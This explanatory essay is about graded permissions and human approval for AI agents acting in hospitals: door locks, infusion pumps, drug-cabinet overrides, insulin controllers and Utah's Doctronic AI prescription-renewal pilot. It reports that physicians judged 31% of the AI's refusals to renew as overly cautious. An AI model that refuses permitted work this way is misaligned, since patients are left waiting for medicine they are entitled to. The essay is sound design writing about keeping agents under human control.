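In this example, an agent helps the front desk of a small hospital. Most doors open freely from the inside, but the memory-care ward is locked in both directions. The table applies the five authorization levels to the agent's requests.

| Command | Level | Approver | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one door | Runs and notifies | None; the software tells the front desk | The door stays locked | People inside can still leave, and the desk can let in anyone stuck outside |
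| Unlock one door for ten seconds | One approver | The front desk, watching the door on camera; for memory care, the nurse in charge | The door stays locked and the visitor gets a number to call | The door relocks by itself, but somebody may already have gone through |
| Unlock one door until further notice | Two independent approvers | The security manager and whoever is in charge of the area behind the door | The door stays locked | Nothing reminds anyone to lock it again |
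| Open all doors | Not available to the agent | Nobody can approve it through the agent; staff use the emergency release | The gateway refuses at once and alerts the desk | One mistake would open the whole building |
| Change who has access | Two independent approvers | The person's manager and the security office | The old list stays in force | One wrong entry can work at many doors, every day, until someone notices |

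The first row covers only doors that open freely from the inside. If staff have left the memory-care door unlocked for an evacuation, locking it again could trap patients, so that command needs approval from the nurse in charge.

Door systems already distinguish a momentary unlock from one that lasts until further notice. SimplexGrinnell's *Door Control Theory of Operations* (2015) describes a detention centre where ordinary doors in common areas get a momentary unlock, while fire exits have a control that keeps them locked or unlocked. If an unauthorized person tries a certain door once every eight hours on average, the chance that someone tries it during a ten-second unlock is about 1 in 2,900. Over two hours it is 22%, and over a weekend it is nearly certain. The approvers should therefore replace "until further notice" with an end time whenever they can. The door controller, not the agent,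 has to run the timer, as with a silenced alarm.

Changing the access list can do as much harm as unlocking a door. Adding the wrong person gives them ongoing access, and removing the wrong person can keep a nurse out of the drug storage room during an emergency. The agent can draft changes for both approvers to check, but it must never be able to change its own access or that of anyone who approves its requests.

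Leaving a door locked when nobody answers is acceptable here only because people can get out without the agent and clinical staff can get in with their own badges. If the badge system fails, clinical staff need a physical key.

A lock can also report that it is locked while the door is open, for example because someone has propped the door with a chair. After each ten-second unlock, the gateway should read a separate sensor on the door. If the door is still open half a minute later, the gateway should alert the front desk, and someone has to close it.

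## Medical devices and drug orders

Hospitals have used graded drug permissions for decades. A nurse may give some medicines alone but needs a colleague's check for others, and many infusion pumps block certain doses no matter who enters them. The equipment also records what people do when it warns or blocks them, so the evidence about overrides is much better here than for doors.

### Soft and hard limits on pumps

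A smart pump holds a drug library, which lists acceptable doses for each drug in each part of the hospital. When a nurse chooses a drug and enters a rate, the pump's software checks the rate against the library's limits. According to *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, clinicians can override a soft limit by confirming the entry, but they can't override a hard limit.

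*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* gives counts for both kinds from 2014 to 2016.

| Limit reached | Times | Staff went ahead | Staff cancelled or reprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | 8,075 (79%) | 2,093 |
| Soft minimum | 5,358 | 3,500 (65%) | 1,858 |
| Hard maximum | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Hard minimum | 34 | 0 | 34 |

Despite an override rate of 79%, staff cancelled or changed 2,093 infusions after a soft-maximum warning, 13 times as many as the hard maximum blocked. Those blocked infusions involved rarer and much larger errors, including attempts to give up to 29 times the maximum dose. Of 20 hard stops examined closely, 15 were real discrepancies, and the other five may have been staff trying to fill the tubing quickly.

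These counts leave out every error that stays within the limits. The ECLIPSE protocol cites a survey of one hospital that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The survey's researchers estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of those errors. By contrast, *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites 1,136 errors prevented in an adult intensive care unit over two years. These findings can both be true because the second doesn't include errors the pumps missed.

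*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how a Finnish neonatal unit tested its pump limits before relying on them. Researchers programmed pumps with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and 73% of these entries set off an alert. When they entered a rate meant for a different drug, only 24% did. The drug library contains the usual range for each drug but not what the doctor ordered for the particular baby, and a rate meant for one drug is often normal for another.

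An agent could help with this gap without authority over the pump. It could compare each programmed rate with the order in the patient's chart and tell the nurse when they differ. It shouldn't be able to choose the drug's entry in the library, because that entry determines which limits the pump applies. If an agent labelled a morphine infusion as saline, the pump would apply the limits for saline.

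### Prescribing alerts

Doctors get similar warnings when they prescribe, for example that two drugs interact or that a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate varied even more, from 29% to 100%.

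*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Clinicians overrode about 60% of nearly 25,000 alerts. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate.

If, as a rough guide, 68% of all clinicians' overrides were right, then of every 100 alerts they would accept 40, rightly override 41 and wrongly override 19. Turning all the alerts into hard stops would block 41 proper orders to catch 19 bad ones. An agent's designer has to make the same calculation for any warning that people mostly dismiss, which requires knowing how many of the dismissals were right.

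Alerts seem to help overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. In one exception, surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Another exception was a trial of a much stronger block.

### The trial of a nearly hard stop

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes serious bleeding much more likely. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested whether a computer could keep clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals from prescribing the two drugs together. They assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, the stop blocked the order unless the clinician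 certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

The main measure was whether the clinician left the order alone for ten minutes after the alert. Clinicians did so after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 alerts without it (13.5%).

The hospitals' ethics board at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that giving the control group anything less would be unethical. Six months into the trial, the board stopped it because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm.

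At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. The block therefore led them to drop about 85 more, but it also caused four delays, about one for every 21 additional orders dropped. Whether the block was worthwhile depends on how many bleeds those 85 changes prevented, which the ten-minute measure can't show. The measure also counts it as a success when a clinician gives up on an order the patient needed.

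The block worked because it was hard to override, which is also why it did harm. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. A call is slower than a pop-up, but it lets two people discuss the order and find another treatment.

When a hospital blocks an agent's drug order, it should immediately notify a named clinician. An hour or two later, its software should check that the patient has received some treatment for the condition.

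### The Vanderbilt override

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. A doctor had ordered the sedative midazolam for her. Her nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to a computerized drug cabinet and typed "VE", for the brand name Versed. Nothing came up, because the cabinet listed Murphey's drug under its generic name. Vaught switched to the override, which gives access to drugs beyond the patient's own list, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it and left, and Murphey died the next day.

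Brett Kelman reported for Kaiser Health News that Vaught went past at least five warnings or pop-ups, according to investigators' documents. The vial's cap was labeled "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Another sign was that vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, while midazolam comes as a liquid.

Vaught told Tennessee's nursing board that nurses used the override every day, which makes the mistake easier to understand. The hospital was replacing its records system, and she said it had told nurses to use the override to get around the resulting delays. Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. When staff use an override this often, it no longer marks anything as unusual, as with the Therac-25's error messages.

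Federal inspectors investigated in 2018 after an anonymous complaint. They faulted the hospital for giving staff no guidance on monitoring patients after such a drug, and the hospital had to submit a plan of correction to keep its Medicare payments. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organization, recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name. One maker, Omnicell, added this as an option in 2020, and its competitor BD said in 2022 that it would make the requirement standard. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

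Requiring five letters would probably have prevented this mix-up, but it leaves the override as broad as before. Emergency access to a bag of fluid doesn't have to include access to paralysing drugs. Those could require a second person, or be kept in a sealed kit that looks like nothing else in the cabinet.

An agent that looks up drugs by name could easily make Vaught's mistake, since taking the first match is a common software error. Its request should include the number of the doctor's order instead of a drug name, and the cabinet should release only what that order lists. The agent should not be able to override this restriction.

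### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Some medical devices already change drug doses without a person approving each change. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and many wear a pump that supplies it all day. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers.

Control-IQ, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2019 for Tandem's pumps, is an example of how such software limits its own doses. The original version predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and gives less insulin if the level is heading down, or none if it is heading below 70 milligrams per decilitre. If the prediction is above 180, it can add a correction dose. It gives only 60% of the correction dose it calculates, never more than 6 units, and at most once an hour.

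The 60% rule matters most when the sensor is wrong. Suppose the true level is 110 but the sensor shows a steady 200, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40. The full correction to 110 would be 2.25 units, which would push the true level down by 90, to about 20. That can kill. The reduced dose of 1.35 units would bring it to about 56, which is too low but which the wearer can usually treat with something sugary. (Real bodies are less tidy than this, and the software also counts insulin already given.)

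If the readings stop altogether, Control-IQ keeps adjusting insulin delivery for 20 minutes, and then the pump returns to the background rate that the wearer set up with a clinician. The pump keeps delivering insulin because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours.

In a six-month randomized trial of 168 people, published in 2019, the system raised the share of time users spent in the healthy glucose range from 61% to 71%. The share stayed at 59% in the control group, whose members adjusted their own pumps. Nobody had an episode of severely low blood sugar, but one person using the system developed ketoacidosis after a fault in the tubing that carries insulin into the body.

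The FDA's rules for insulin pumps that take commands from separate software require the maker to show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it resumes, and that the pump handles whatever goes wrong in between. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices in general, which adjust treatment based on measurements of the patient's body, the agency asks makers to plan a fallback mode. It also asks them to consider whether users will stop paying attention or won't realize that the device has handed control back to them.

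An insulin controller calculates one number from a few inputs, so its maker can test it on thousands of simulated patients. A language model that reads charts and messages can't be tested nearly as thoroughly. The FDA told the Associated Press in July 2026 that it had not authorized any AI chatbot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the agency plans a hands-off approach, which leaves much of the decision to the states. Utah has gone furthest, while Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI companies and legislators in Idaho and Iowa have proposed licensing medical AI.

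### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service. The state suspended some of its rules for the trial. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. The service can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

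The system confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and checks a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement relaxes the review in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
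| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts differ on the details. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the first 250 requests are counted separately for each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians sample only 10% of cases in the second stage.

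The biggest step is from stage one to stage two, because a doctor who reviews a renewal afterwards can no longer withhold it. Patients renewing a long-term drug often have a few tablets left, so a same-day review could still come before they start the new supply, but a review a week later probably wouldn't.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, it asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused because a physician was still approving each renewal. That was a fair answer about stage one, but the board objected mostly to what comes after that stage.

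According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company's public figure is 97%, which also counts renewals that a second physician found appropriate after the first had doubts. Because the second physician reviews only the cases the first doubted, this method can only raise the rate. The 91% may understate Doctronic's accuracy, since doctors also disagree with each other.

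Later figures, which Nonalgorithmic takes from local reporting, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 cases, both physicians disagreed with it on safety grounds, which is more than 2% of the completed renewals if all 13 were among them. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet either.

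Agreement between the AI and a physician is also weaker evidence when both have the same incomplete information. The American College of Physicians has objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool can safely act independently. Perrone notes that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Some other drugs on the list need regular blood tests. The system asks patients whether they have had their tests, but a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that it has access to the results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to health records a condition of the pilot. The pilot should require that access for drugs that need blood tests.

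The agreement lists what to measure before each stage but sets no pass marks. A second Utah pilot does set them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That is better, but the samples are small. Four disagreements in 250 would pass, as would nine in 1,000, yet these results are compatible with true disagreement rates as high as 3.7% and 1.6%, respectively. Such rates may be tolerable for hay fever tablets but are not for blood thinners.

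Physicians also thought that 31% of Doctronic's refusals to renew were "overly cautious". Those patients went to a doctor instead of being left without their medicine, which avoids the worst of what happened in Philadelphia. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That is reasonable, but the count of reviewed renewals should then restart for the affected drugs, as it would after a change of model. The FDA lets makers of AI devices file a plan in advance that lists each intended change and how they will test it, and Utah could ask for the same.

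In October, the state went further and let an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that a doctor must review every case.

### An agent's permissions on one pump

Suppose the agent on the ward can reach a single pump. This week the pump is giving a patient morphine after surgery. Next week it will give another patient norepinephrine, which holds up dangerously low blood pressure. The doctor's order sets a narrow range for each patient, such as 1 to 3 milligrams of morphine an hour. The library's limits are wider, with a soft maximum of 5 and a hard maximum of 10. (These figures are for illustration only.)

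| Request | Morphine | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rate and the alarms | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| Suggest a new rate | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| Lower the rate within the ordered range | Runs and notifies | Two independent approvers, in advance |
| Raise the rate within the ordered range | One approver | Two independent approvers, in advance |
| Exceed the soft or the hard limit | Not available to the agent | Not available to the agent |
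| Stop the pump | Runs and notifies | Not available to the agent, which calls the nurse |

An agent can lower a morphine dose and notify the nurse, because a mistaken decrease leaves the patient in pain until the nurse reads the notice. A clinician has to approve any increase first, since too much morphine can stop the patient's breathing. With norepinephrine, a mistake in either direction can kill within minutes, and so can waiting for a signature. Approval therefore comes in advance, as with the syringe switch. Two clinicians agree to a rule such as "keep the blood pressure between these two values, changing the dose in steps no larger than this, for the next four hours".

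Nurses can override a soft limit at the pump, but the agent can't. Staff in the neonatal study exceeded the soft maximum 79% of the time, and at least some of them had looked at the baby first. If an agent could confirm its own warnings, the soft limit would only record what the agent did, not stop it.

People are most likely to get the last row of the table wrong, because stopping a pump feels safe. Stopping morphine nearly always is safe, but it does very little. The body takes roughly two and a half hours to clear half of a dose, so about 95% of the drug is still there ten minutes after the pump stops. A patient who has had too much may need somebody to give the antidote, naloxone. Norepinephrine has a half-life of about two and a half minutes, so ten minutes after its pump stops, only about 6% of the drug remains and the patient's blood pressure may have collapsed.

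If the norepinephrine is running five times too fast, leaving the rate unchanged is also dangerous. The safe state for this pump is the last rate a clinician approved, with an alarm that calls a nurse to the bedside. The nurse can still stop the pump by hand. Insulin pumps fall back in much the same way when their glucose readings fail.

A similar rule should apply to missing data. If the blood-pressure readings stop for more than a minute, the agent should lose its permission to change the norepinephrine rate, and the pump should hold its current rate, if that is still within the approved range, while the nurse checks the line. If the breathing monitor stops sending data during a morphine infusion, the pump should run at the ordered rate or the current one, whichever is lower.

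The device has to return to the approved rate on its own, without a command from the agent, just as a silenced alarm turns back on when its timer runs out.
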